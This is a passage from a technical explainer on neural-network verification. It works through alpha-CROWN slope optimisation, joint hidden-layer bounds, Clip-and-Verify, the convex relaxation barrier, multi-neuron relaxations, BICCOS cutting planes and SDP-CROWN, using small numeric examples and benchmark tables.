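Alpha-CROWN can stop at any step and still give a valid bound. Salman and colleagues point out that this is true of dual searches in general, but not of primal ones. In the example, a primal solver might have reached the feasible point x = (−1, 0) with all three ReLU outputs at 0, where y is 0.6. If it stopped there, 0.6 would not be a valid lower bound, because the true minimum is 0.1. An interrupted linear-programming solver can give a sound bound only if it also has valid multipliers.

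The dual's constraints are also easier to satisfy. The primal variables must satisfy every layer's equations at once, which general-purpose solvers typically handle by repeatedly solving large linear systems. The backward pass satisfies the dual's equations automatically, because it computes each layer's multipliers from those of the next layer. The only remaining constraint is that each slope stays between 0 and 1, and clipping each slope separately enforces this. The example then has two slopes to optimise instead of eight primal variables.

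The remaining computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. They can also compute many bounds on the same network in one batch, because the bounds use the same weight matrices. By contrast, Salman and colleagues estimated that solving a linear program for one neuron took about 10 seconds on their processors. At that rate, a network with 10,000 neurons and ten test images would take more than 11 days without parallel computing.

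Other dual methods can run on GPUs too. Wang and colleagues compare their approach with Lagrangian decomposition, which solves a small problem for each layer and uses multipliers to make neighbouring layers agree. Its best bound is also the LP bound, but they report that it typically takes hundreds of iterations to get close to that bound, while they ran their own optimisation for 20 iterations.

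## Optimising hidden-layer bounds together with the output bound

With l and u fixed, no choice of slopes can give a better output bound than the LP bound. But backward passes also compute l and u for the hidden layers, using their own slopes. Alpha-CROWN can optimise these slopes too, which tightens l and u and can raise the output bound above the original LP bound.

### A second hidden layer for the example network

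Suppose the example network's output y feeds a second hidden layer with two pre-activations, y and y + 2. The new output is

F = max(0, y + 2) − max(0, y)

and the task is to prove that F is always above 1.8. Since y is never below 0.1, both ReLUs are always on, and F is exactly 2 for every input.

CROWN doesn't detect this. Its slopes of 1 give y ≥ 1.5x₁ + 0.1, so its lower bound on y is −1.4, and its upper bound is 2.6. The interval for y is therefore [−1.4, 2.6], and the interval for y + 2 is [0.6, 4.6]. The ReLU on y + 2 is always on, but the ReLU on y looks unstable. The chord for the ReLU on y has slope 2.6/4 = 0.65 and intercept 1.4 × 2.6/4 = 0.91.

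The backward pass for F then goes as follows:

1. Replace max(0, y + 2) by y + 2, which is exact.
2. Replace max(0, y) by its chord, because its coefficient is −1. This gives F ≥ y + 2 − (0.65y + 0.91) = 0.35y + 1.09.
3. Replace h₁ and h₂ by their lower lines, because their coefficients are now 0.35. With slopes of 1, this gives F ≥ 0.35(1.5x₁ + 0.1) + 1.09 = 0.525x₁ + 1.125.
4. Set x₁ to −1, its worst value. The result is F ≥ 0.60.

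Optimising the slopes in step 3 raises the bound, but not enough. With slopes of 0.25, the pass replaces y with the constant 0.1, and the bound rises to 0.35 × 0.1 + 1.09 = 1.125. This is also the LP bound for these values of l and u. The linear program reaches it at x = (0, 0), where y is 0.1 and the chord relaxation allows the ReLU on y to output 0.975 instead of 0.1.

The remaining error comes from the interval for y. Three gradient steps on y's own lower bound, with a step size of 0.25, raised it from −1.4 to 0.1. With l = 0.1, the ReLU on y is always on, and the pass needs no chord:

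F ≥ (y + 2) − y = 2

This proves the property, and the bound is exact.

### Why the linear program can't do the same

Xu and colleagues point out that a linear program optimises only the output bound. It has to treat l and u as constants because the chord constraint would otherwise be nonlinear.

Another problem is that the linear program minimises F, so if l were a variable in it, the solution would use the loosest available value of l, while the bound requires the tightest. Alpha-CROWN avoids this conflict because it maximises the lower bound over all the slopes, including those that determine l.

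A verifier can still get the tighter interval from linear programming by first solving a separate program for y. That program's minimum is 0.1, and a second program with l = 0.1 then gives F ≥ 2. Salman and colleagues solved programs for individual hidden neurons in this way, which took a great deal of computation. Alpha-CROWN's advantage is therefore over the faster and more common arrangement, in which a fast method computes l and u and a linear program bounds only the output.

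### How the gradient reaches the hidden bounds

If the bounds on y and F share one pair of slopes, as in Xu and colleagues' original method, each gradient step changes the bound on F in two ways. It changes the lines that replace h₁ and h₂ in the pass for F, and it changes l, which moves the chord.

While l is negative, the joint bound on F is 2 + l. At the worst input, the pass replaces y with l, where the chord is 0, which gives (l + 2) − 0. This bound has the same derivatives as l, so the optimiser takes the same three steps as before. The table compares the result with those from keeping CROWN's interval for y while using the same slopes, and from solving a new linear program with the latest l.

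| Steps taken | Both slopes | Lower bound on y | F, with CROWN's interval kept | F, optimised jointly | F, new linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.9 | 0.775 | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.95 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.125 | 2 | 2 |

After two steps, the joint bound of 1.60 is well above the original LP bound of 1.125. A new linear program gives a slightly better bound at that point, but it also needs the third step's value of l to prove that F exceeds 1.8.

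At the start, the derivative of the joint bound with respect to each slope is −1, of which −0.35 comes from the lines for h₁ and h₂ and −0.65 from the chord. Optimisation with fixed l and u uses only the −0.35 term.

### Comparisons with linear programs on trained networks

Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern on a trained network in the comparison described earlier. The original linear program used l and u from a fast rule for the slopes. Its bound was much tighter than the one those slopes gave directly, but optimising the slopes soon gave a tighter bound still, and a new linear program improved on that only slightly. They noted that most complete verifiers of the time built their linear programs from unoptimised bounds, or even from interval arithmetic, so the verifiers' bounds would be close to the original program's bound or below it.

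Wang and colleagues tested how often this changes whether an image is verified. They tried to verify 200 images on each of seven convolutional networks, using linear programs with l and u from either CROWN or alpha-CROWN. The table gives the percentage of images verified and the average time per image for four of the networks.

| Network | Linear program, CROWN's l and u | Alpha-CROWN | Linear program, alpha-CROWN's l and u |
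|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 3.5% (22 s) | 14.0% (2.7 s) | 14.0% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 24.0% (119 s) | 25.0% (2.3 s) | 25.0% (95 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5% (147 s) | 42.0% (1.6 s) | 42.0% (152 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% (941 s) | 21.5% (5.5 s) | 21.5% (977 s) |

On the other three networks, all three methods verified the same percentage of images. Optimising the hidden-layer bounds verified 21 more images on the MNIST network, but at most two more on any CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST test allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel, compared with 2/255 for CIFAR-10, which probably left more room to improve the hidden-layer bounds. Once l and u were optimised, the linear program verified no more images than alpha-CROWN on any of the seven networks and took at least ten times as long.

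### How many slopes there are

The earlier count of separate slopes for three hidden layers extends to any depth. With H hidden layers of d unstable neurons each, a neuron in layer i needs 2(i − 1)d slopes, and the total for the hidden-layer bounds is

d × 2d × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = H(H − 1)d²

Wang and colleagues give this total as O(L²d²) slopes for a network with L layers. They shared slopes within each layer, which reduces the total to O(L²d). Xu and colleagues had used a single set of O(Ld) slopes for all the hidden-layer bounds and the output bound.

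For ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the three versions compare as follows:

| Version | Slopes used for hidden-layer bounds |
|---|---|
| Separate slopes for every neuron | 90 million |
| Slopes shared within each layer | 90,000 |
| One set for the whole network | 9,000 |

Sharing slopes can leave a ReLU unstable when separate slopes would make it stable. The earlier example with two outputs shows this if the outputs become hidden neurons. One needs slopes of (0.25, 0.25) for its lower bound to reach 0.1, and the other needs (0.75, 0.75). With separate slopes, both lower bounds are positive and so both ReLUs are always on, but shared slopes can make at most one of the lower bounds positive.

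The gradient of the output bound helps determine which neuron to favour. If both slopes equal t, the sum of the two lower bounds is −0.8 for every t from 0.25 to 0.75, so maximising this sum would not favour either neuron. But if the output depends mainly on the first neuron, the gradient of the output bound moves the slopes towards 0.25.

Separate slopes avoid this conflict, so a verifier can make each hidden bound as tight as possible. Chiu and colleagues describe alpha-CROWN as working layer by layer, using the optimised bounds for the earlier layers to determine the intervals for the next and then choosing the best slopes for that layer. Tightening an interval can never lower the LP bound, because the triangle for a smaller interval lies inside the triangle for a larger one.

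### Non-convexity and soundness

Joint optimisation is harder than optimising the output bound alone. With fixed l and u, the bound on F is a concave function of the slopes for h₁ and h₂, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. The bound is no longer concave when l can change, because l appears in the denominator of the chord's slope.

Suppose the slopes in the pass for F stay at 0.25 and only those in the separate pass for y vary. The bound on F is 1.125 when the lower bound on y is −1.4, and 2 when it is 0. Halfway between, at −0.7, the bound on F is about 1.47. A concave function would be at least the average of the two endpoint values there, which is 1.56, so the bound is not concave. In deeper networks, the products of slopes from different layers are a second source of non-convexity.

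Gradient steps may therefore miss the best joint bound, but every bound they produce is still sound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give valid bounds on the second layer's pre-activations, so the chords built from these bounds are also valid. The same reasoning applies to the third layer, and so on to the output. Keeping the best l and u found so far is also safe, because each was valid when the verifier computed it.

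However, the optimiser must change l and u only through the slopes. If it could lower the upper bound on y directly to 0, the pass would treat the ReLU on y as always off and certify F ≥ 2.1, although F is always 2.

### Which hidden bounds verifiers optimise

Some hidden bounds need no optimisation, such as those of the first layer and of ReLUs that interval arithmetic already shows to be stable. Luna creates slopes only when a pass first reaches an unstable ReLU. It stores the slopes for hidden-layer bounds separately from the slopes for the output so that it can optimise both sets together.

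Alpha-beta-CROWN still uses joint optimisation, as its developers describe in the contest reports by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and by Ladner and colleagues (2026). For smaller networks, it also passes the tight hidden-layer bounds from alpha-CROWN to a mixed-integer solver.

The verifier usually stops updating most hidden bounds once branch and bound begins. Wang and colleagues found it too slow to recompute them for every subproblem, so they optimised them once for the whole input set and then updated only the bounds of the neurons they had split. This made each subproblem's bound looser, but it let the verifier examine many more subproblems in the same time. This worked better overall for most of their networks.

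Even a single round of joint optimisation at the start can save time later. Wang and colleagues ran their complete verifier with and without it on three CIFAR-10 networks. The average time fell from 140 to 118 seconds on one network and from 91 to 78 on another. On the third, which was easy to verify, the number of subproblems fell from 100 to 41, but the time rose from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds.

### Tightening hidden bounds during case splitting

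Fixed hidden bounds become looser relative to the true ranges as the cases get smaller. In the example, CROWN's lower bound on y over the whole box is −1.4, the minimum of the linear bound 1.5x₁ + 0.1. If a verifier splits the box at x₁ = 0, the half with x₁ ≥ 0 keeps the bound of −1.4, although the linear bound's minimum there is 0.1. Storing the linear bound and concretising it again on this half would show that the ReLU on y is stable, without another backward pass.

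*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method for updating hidden bounds in every subproblem. In an example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, repeating the backward passes can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while concretising the stored bounds again takes 0.3 seconds.

To get a smaller input set, the method uses two kinds of linear condition that branch and bound produces anyway:

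- **Output conditions.** Suppose the linear lower bound on the output is a·x + c. The property already holds wherever this is positive, so the verifier only needs to consider inputs with a·x + c ≤ 0.
- **Case conditions.** If a case assumes z ≥ 0 for some hidden neuron, the linear upper bound on z must be at least 0 too. If it assumes z ≤ 0, the linear lower bound must be at most 0.

Ehlers had already used conditions on the output to tighten hidden bounds in his linear programs. Clip-and-Verify replaces the general-purpose solver with two faster procedures that run on GPUs.

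For example, let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and suppose a case requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. A hidden neuron v has the stored bound v ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, whose right-hand side has a minimum of −3.5 over the whole box.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the remaining inputs. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 0, and by symmetry so must x₂. Both inputs now range over [0, 1], and the stored bound gives v ≥ −0.5 on this new box. Shrinking the box improves the bounds of many neurons at once, and applying each condition takes only a simple formula per input.

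Complete clipping uses the condition itself. It subtracts a multiple β of x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is never negative in this case, from the stored bound:

v ≥ (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ + β − 0.5, with β ≥ 0

Over the original box, the minimum is β − 0.5 − |2 − β| − |1 − β|. This is a concave function with kinks at β = 1 and β = 2, where its values are −0.5 and 0.5. The best choice is β = 2, which gives v ≥ 0.5, so the ReLU on v is always on in this case. The exact optimum can be found by sorting the kinks when there is one condition, but the method adjusts one multiplier at a time when there are several.

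In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one round of this procedure took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was similarly accurate. The procedure still treats each neuron separately, so on large networks the method applies it only to the neurons that a scoring rule ranks as likely to matter most. If either procedure finds that no input satisfies the conditions, the verifier can discard the subproblem.

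### What clipping gained

Zhou and colleagues compared alpha-beta-CROWN with and without clipping on three sets of problems where the verifier splits the input box. The problems involve neural controllers (lsnc), aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) and computer systems (nn4sys). The table gives the total number of subproblems and total time for the verified instances. The relaxed version clips each box after splitting it.

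| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but each one took longer. On lsnc it removed 96% of the subproblems and cut the time by 27%. On nn4sys it removed about half of them but took much longer than no clipping. It verified only one more instance on acasxu and no additional instances on lsnc or nn4sys.

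The gains were larger on harder control problems. In their slides on the method, Zhou and colleagues report that complete clipping cut the time to verify a cart-pole controller from 1,602 to 142 seconds. For a quadrotor controller, the verifier failed to finish in three days without clipping. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the region to verify was larger, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

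Clipping also helped when the verifier split ReLUs instead of inputs. It raised the number of verified instances from 119 to 126 for the CIFAR-100 image classifiers and from 135 to 140 for the TinyImageNet ones. At most 168 and 157 instances could have been verified, because attacks had found counterexamples to the rest. Li and colleagues now list Clip-and-Verify among alpha-beta-CROWN's options for cases where standard bounds remain loose.

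## Looseness that no choice of slope removes

Alpha-CROWN brings the example network's lower bound on y up to its exact value, but the upper bound stays at 2.6, although y never exceeds 1.6. The upper bound comes from the chords of the two unstable ReLUs, which have no slope to adjust:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2

Tighter pre-activation bounds can't help either, because [−2, 2] is already the exact range of both z₁ and z₂.

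Looking at the two ReLUs together gives a better inequality:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, there are three cases to check:

- If both ReLUs are on, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₁ ≤ 1.
- If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + |x₂|, which is at most x₁ + 1.
- If both are off, the sum is 0, and x₁ + 1 is never negative.

With h₃ = x₁ + 1, this gives y ≤ 0.5x₁ + 1.1, which is at most 1.6, the true maximum.

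The chords don't capture this because each one bounds a single ReLU. The chord for h₁ has to allow for z₁ = 2, which happens at x = (1, 1), and the chord for h₂ has to allow for z₂ = 2, which happens at (1, −1). At (1, 0), halfway between, each ReLU outputs 1, but its chord allows 1.5. A linear program with both triangles also gives 2.6, for the same reason.

### Geometric and functional loss

Chiu and colleagues distinguish two sources of looseness. Geometric loss arises when a verifier replaces the set of pre-activations that a layer can produce with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss arises when the verifier's linear bounds are loose even over that simpler set.

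For a single layer, alpha-CROWN has only geometric loss. Its simpler set is the box formed by the neurons' separate intervals. As noted earlier, some choice of slopes gives the exact minimum over this box, and the chords are exact over it too. In the example, the box contains the point z₁ = z₂ = 2, where h₁ + h₂ and the chords' bound are both 4. But no input produces that point. The pairs that do occur lie in the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the box.

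Salman and colleagues proved that over a box, the convex hull of a whole ReLU layer consists only of the individual triangles. Treating ReLUs jointly therefore helps only if the verifier has information about their inputs beyond the separate intervals. A joint constraint such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is valid only because the diamond excludes the corners of the box.

The difference between the box and the true set can grow with the number of neurons. Suppose a layer's pre-activations fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The smallest box around it is [−1, 1]ⁿ, whose corners are √n away from the centre. To see the effect on a bound, consider the largest possible value of h₁ + … + hₙ:

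- The true maximum is √n, reached when every z equals 1/√n.
- Each chord is z/2 + ½, so together they give a bound of √n/2 + n/2.

With 100 neurons, the true maximum is 10 and the bound is 55. The concretisation step still uses the exact ball, so the error comes from the chords' intercepts, which must be high enough for the whole box.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues measured how much this looseness matters on trained networks. They solved linear programs with the full triangle, first to find l and u for every hidden neuron and then to bound the margins. This took the 22 CPU-years mentioned earlier. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately over its interval can get tighter bounds than these, including alpha-CROWN with the best slopes. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

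In one experiment, they computed certified radii for ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average ℓ∞ radii for some of the MNIST networks. The fast method is Wong and Kolter's dual network with fixed slopes. It also supplies l and u when the linear program bounds only the output. The last column gives the average size of the smallest successful change an attack found.

| Network and training | Fast method | Linear program, output only | Linear program, every neuron | Attack |
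|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, normal | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Small convolutional, trained on the fast method's bound | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.227 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500, adversarial | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.129 |

On MNIST networks trained normally or on attack-altered images (adversarial training), the attack's radius was typically 1.5 to 5 times the best certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 1.5 to 2.

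Weak attacks could explain part of this gap. A second experiment compared the relaxation with an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was adversarially trained, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The solver proved that the network classified at least 65.6% of the MNIST test images correctly under every allowed change. The linear programs proved this for only 38.4%. The relaxation therefore failed to prove robustness for at least 27% of the test images, even though the network was robust on them.

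### Do hidden-layer bounds or training explain the gap?

Loose hidden-layer bounds explain some of the gap. Before rounding, solving linear programs for the hidden neurons as well raised the certified radius by 16% on the normally trained convolutional network and by 30% on the network with nine hidden layers. But even with the tightest hidden-layer bounds that the triangle relaxation allows, the attack's radius on the nine-layer network was still 4.5 times the certified radius.

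Training makes a larger difference. The relaxation is much tighter on networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which optimises the certified bound. The next table covers three networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It gives upper limits on the share of MNIST test images that each network can get wrong after some allowed change to the image.

| Training | Change per pixel | Error on unchanged images | Mixed-integer solver | Linear program, every neuron |
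|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.1% | 48.7% | 65.7% |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 0.1 | 4.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 0.3 | 39.2% | 59.9% | 60.2% |

The solver finished in time on the networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, so its figures for them are exact. With changes of up to 0.3, the relaxation is almost exact too, but the network misclassifies 39% of the unchanged images. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier may not matter if training can produce networks that are both accurate and easy to bound.

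A later theorem limits how tight training can make the bounds. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed that a ReLU network can compute any convex or monotone piecewise-linear function of one input in a way that lets the triangle relaxation give exact bounds on every input box. With two inputs, this is impossible even for max(x₁, x₂).

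The simplest network for this function computes x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). If both inputs range over [0, 1], the chord is (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ½, so at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the relaxation allows an output of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The proof that no other network avoids the problem goes as follows:

1. Take any finite ReLU network that computes the maximum. Its ReLUs switch along finitely many boundaries, so some small box centred on the line x₁ = x₂ contains no switching except on that line.
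2. Inside this box, every unstable ReLU depends only on x₁ − x₂. The whole network can then be replaced by a linear function plus a single multiple of max(0, x₁ − x₂), without making the triangle relaxation any looser.
3. Only x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) has this form and equals the maximum, and its relaxation is loose. The original network's relaxation must therefore be loose too.

Exact bounds for max(x₁, x₂) are easy to find by other means. The function never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives both bounds.

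The theorem rules out exact bounds, but it allows very close ones. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any chosen error, there is an approximating network on which even interval arithmetic is accurate to within that error. This result does not establish whether training can find such a network without losing accuracy.

### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

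The triangle describes h in terms of z alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes h in terms of all the values that feed into z. Each of these values has its own interval, and the new relaxation is the convex hull of the ReLU's output over the resulting box.

For h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) in the example, this replaces the chord by two inequalities:

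h₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and h₁ ≤ x₂ + 1

Their average is the old chord, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, so together they are tighter. Similarly, h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. A linear program with these inequalities lowers the upper bound on y from 2.6 to 2.1, which closes half of the gap. It reaches 2.1 at x = (0, 0) by setting both h₁ and h₂ to 1. Each neuron's new relaxation allows this value, but the joint inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 excludes the combination.

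For a neuron z = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, let pᵢ be the end of input i's interval that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest, and let qᵢ be the other end. Each upper inequality uses a set I of inputs and one further input j. Let s(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at their p ends and all others are at their q ends. If s(I) is at least 0 but adding j to I would make it negative, then

h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + s(I)(xⱼ − pⱼ)/(qⱼ − pⱼ)

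where the sum runs over the inputs in I. For h₁, taking I = {1} and j = 2 gives s(I) = −1 + 1 = 0, and the inequality becomes h₁ ≤ x₁ + 1.

The difficulty is the number of inequalities. A neuron with two inputs has at most two, but one with 20 inputs can have more than 1.8 million. To avoid listing them all, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use a procedure that takes a point the current relaxation allows and finds the inequality that the point violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. A simpler version sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from p towards q, then adds them to I in that order until the next one would make s(I) negative.

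They built two verifiers on this procedure. OptC2V adds the violated inequalities to a linear program. FastC2V uses backward passes like CROWN's. After each pass, it works out the values the relaxation gave to the hidden neurons, then replaces upper lines with inequalities that those values violate. In their experiments, FastC2V did better than a linear program with the triangle at every neuron, so a fast method can get past the barrier. FastC2V still assumes that a neuron's inputs vary independently within their intervals, and it treats each neuron separately.

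### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations search for constraints like h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 automatically. One of these methods, k-ReLU, jointly bounds groups of at most k unstable ReLUs in a layer. With k = 2, it can find the missing constraint in the example if it is given the diamond of possible pre-activations. The amount of computation grows quickly with group size, since k ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns.

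Grouping only unstable neurons can miss useful constraints. The network x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with inputs between 0 and 1, has one unstable ReLU, so k-ReLU gives the same upper bound as the triangle relaxation, 1.5. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that linking this ReLU to the neuron that carries x₂ gives h ≤ 1 − x₂, where h is the ReLU's output. The network's output is then at most 1, which is exact. By nesting such networks, they also get exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1.

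They then asked whether enough computation could make these relaxations exact for every network. It can't, even if the verifier computes the exact convex hull for every layer. Their counterexample has two inputs in [−1, 1] and a first layer with outputs

h₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives (h₁, h₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). The convex hull contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. But no input produces (1, 1), and the true minimum is 1. Constraints on later layers can't exclude this point, because it is a valid input to those layers. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

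Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the limit unless the relaxation covers the whole network at once. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues extend the counterexample with layers that pass their values on unchanged. These layers separate its two parts, so no single group of layers relaxed together contains enough of both to exclude the impossible point. They call the result a universal convex barrier and checked their proofs in Lean.

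Multi-neuron relaxations still have an advantage in principle. Every continuous piecewise-linear function can be written as a network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly on a given input set. With the triangle relaxation, no such network exists even for max(x₁, x₂). The proof doesn't give a practical method because it adds layers that clip the output to its exact range, which the verifier would have to know already. The practical way to get exact answers is to split the problem into cases.

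### Cutting planes

A verifier can also start with the triangles and add constraints only where they help. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that excludes some points the relaxation allows without excluding any that the verifier still needs to consider. For example, the cut h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 excludes the point with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 at x = (1, 0).

Bound propagation can use a cut without a linear-programming solver. Since x₁ + 1 − h₁ − h₂ is never negative, adding any non-negative multiple of it to y gives an expression that is at least y. Adding it once cancels h₁ and h₂:

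y ≤ (h₁ + h₂ − 0.5h₃ + 0.6) + (x₁ + 1 − h₁ − h₂) = 0.5x₁ + 1.1

This gives the exact maximum, 1.6. In general, gradient steps can choose the multiples at the same time as the slopes.

The hard part is finding good cuts. GCP-CROWN, a method from 2022, gets them from a mixed-integer solver and uses them in bound propagation on a GPU. This greatly improved results on many problems, but on large networks the solver may run out of time before it returns any cuts (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*).

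Their own method, BICCOS, takes cuts from cases that branch and bound has already verified. Let s be 1 if a ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, where the relaxation also allows values in between. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input that turns neurons 1 and 3 off. Any remaining counterexample must then have at least one of them on, which gives the cut

s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1

The cut excludes real inputs, but only ones for which the verifier has already proved the property. It can tighten the bounds in every other case, including those where the verifier has not yet split either neuron.

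A cut that involves fewer neurons is stronger, so BICCOS tries to drop neurons that are unnecessary for the proof. If turning neuron 3 off is enough to prove the property, the cut becomes s₃ ≥ 1, and the verifier can treat neuron 3 as on from then on. BICCOS also runs many short searches before the main one, which can find hundreds of useful cuts. It is part of alpha-beta-CROWN and scales to CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks that were too large for GCP-CROWN's solver.

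Cuts help less when the main problem is the shape of the input set. In Chiu and colleagues' tests with ℓ2 perturbations, BICCOS verified at most 1.5 percentage points more of the images than Beta-CROWN, which uses branch and bound without these cuts.

### SDP-CROWN

For ℓ2 perturbations, geometric loss can make alpha-CROWN almost useless. Chiu and colleagues tested it on nine networks trained with Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how fast the outputs can change with the input. On one, a large convolutional MNIST network, alpha-CROWN verified none of the images, while a method that multiplies together simple limits on how much each layer can stretch its input verified 77%.

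Semidefinite programming can capture the round shape that the box loses. It puts the products of pairs of variables in a matrix M and requires M to be positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. This links the neurons and can give very tight ℓ2 bounds. But according to Chiu and colleagues, it still takes too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

SDP-CROWN, from 2025, uses semidefinite programming to derive better lines for bound propagation. In the earlier unit-ball example, it can keep the chords' slopes of ½ but lower their combined intercept from n/2 to √n/2, because max(0, z) − z/2 equals |z|/2 and the |z| values sum to at most √n over the ball. With 100 neurons, this lowers the bound from 55 to 10, the exact maximum.

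The method is less effective when the weights stretch the ball unevenly. SDP-CROWN describes each layer's pre-activations by an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons, and this can be much too wide in some directions. For example, let x lie in the unit disc, with

z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂

Then z₁ − z₂ = 0.2x₂, which stays within [−0.2, 0.2]. SDP-CROWN encloses the pairs (z₁, z₂) in a disc of radius √2, where z₁ − z₂ can be as large as 2, ten times its true maximum. It can also have functional loss when the ellipsoid isn't centred at zero, because it takes its slopes from alpha-CROWN's family of lines.

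Chiu and colleagues' 2026 version, affine-image SDP-CROWN, addresses both problems. It describes the pre-activations as Wx + b, with x in an ellipsoid around the previous layer's values, so it keeps the tilt and narrowness that the weights produce. This description is exact for the first layer's pre-activations when the input set is an ℓ2 ball. The method also optimises the slopes freely.

Using this description exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step. The method instead requires the diagonal entry in each row of the matrix to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. This condition is stricter but takes less computation to check. Any matrix that meets it is positive semidefinite, so the bound stays sound, though it may be looser than the bound from the full program. The method also optimises scaling factors, which reduce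 this loss. In convolutional layers, most entries of the matrix are zero, so a GPU can check the condition quickly.

The next table gives verified accuracy on five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe. The attack column gives the highest share that could be safe. BICCOS is the only method in the table that uses branch and bound.

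| Network | ℓ2 radius | Alpha-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.15 | 3% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8/255 | 5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
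| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 32/255 | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 53% |

The new version's verified accuracy was 17 to 57.5 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method on each network. The new version took 4 to 25 seconds per image on average, compared with about 2.5 seconds for alpha-CROWN and more than 100 for BICCOS. Adding branch and bound raised its verified accuracy further, to 96.5% on the adversarially trained MNIST network and 49% on CNN-A-Adv.

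The verifier applied the new description only to the first layer of these five networks. The method currently supports only ReLU networks. Chiu and colleagues extend the theory to other norms, including ℓ∞, but their experiments cover only ℓ2 perturbations.

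## Optimised slopes inside branch and bound

Alpha-CROWN can't lower the example network's upper bound of 2.6, because the chords that produce it have no adjustable slopes. Branch and bound removes chords by dividing the problem into cases in which more of the ReLUs are stable. It bounds each case separately and keeps the worst result. Xu and colleagues developed alpha-CROWN as a fast way to bound these cases.

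### Splitting a ReLU

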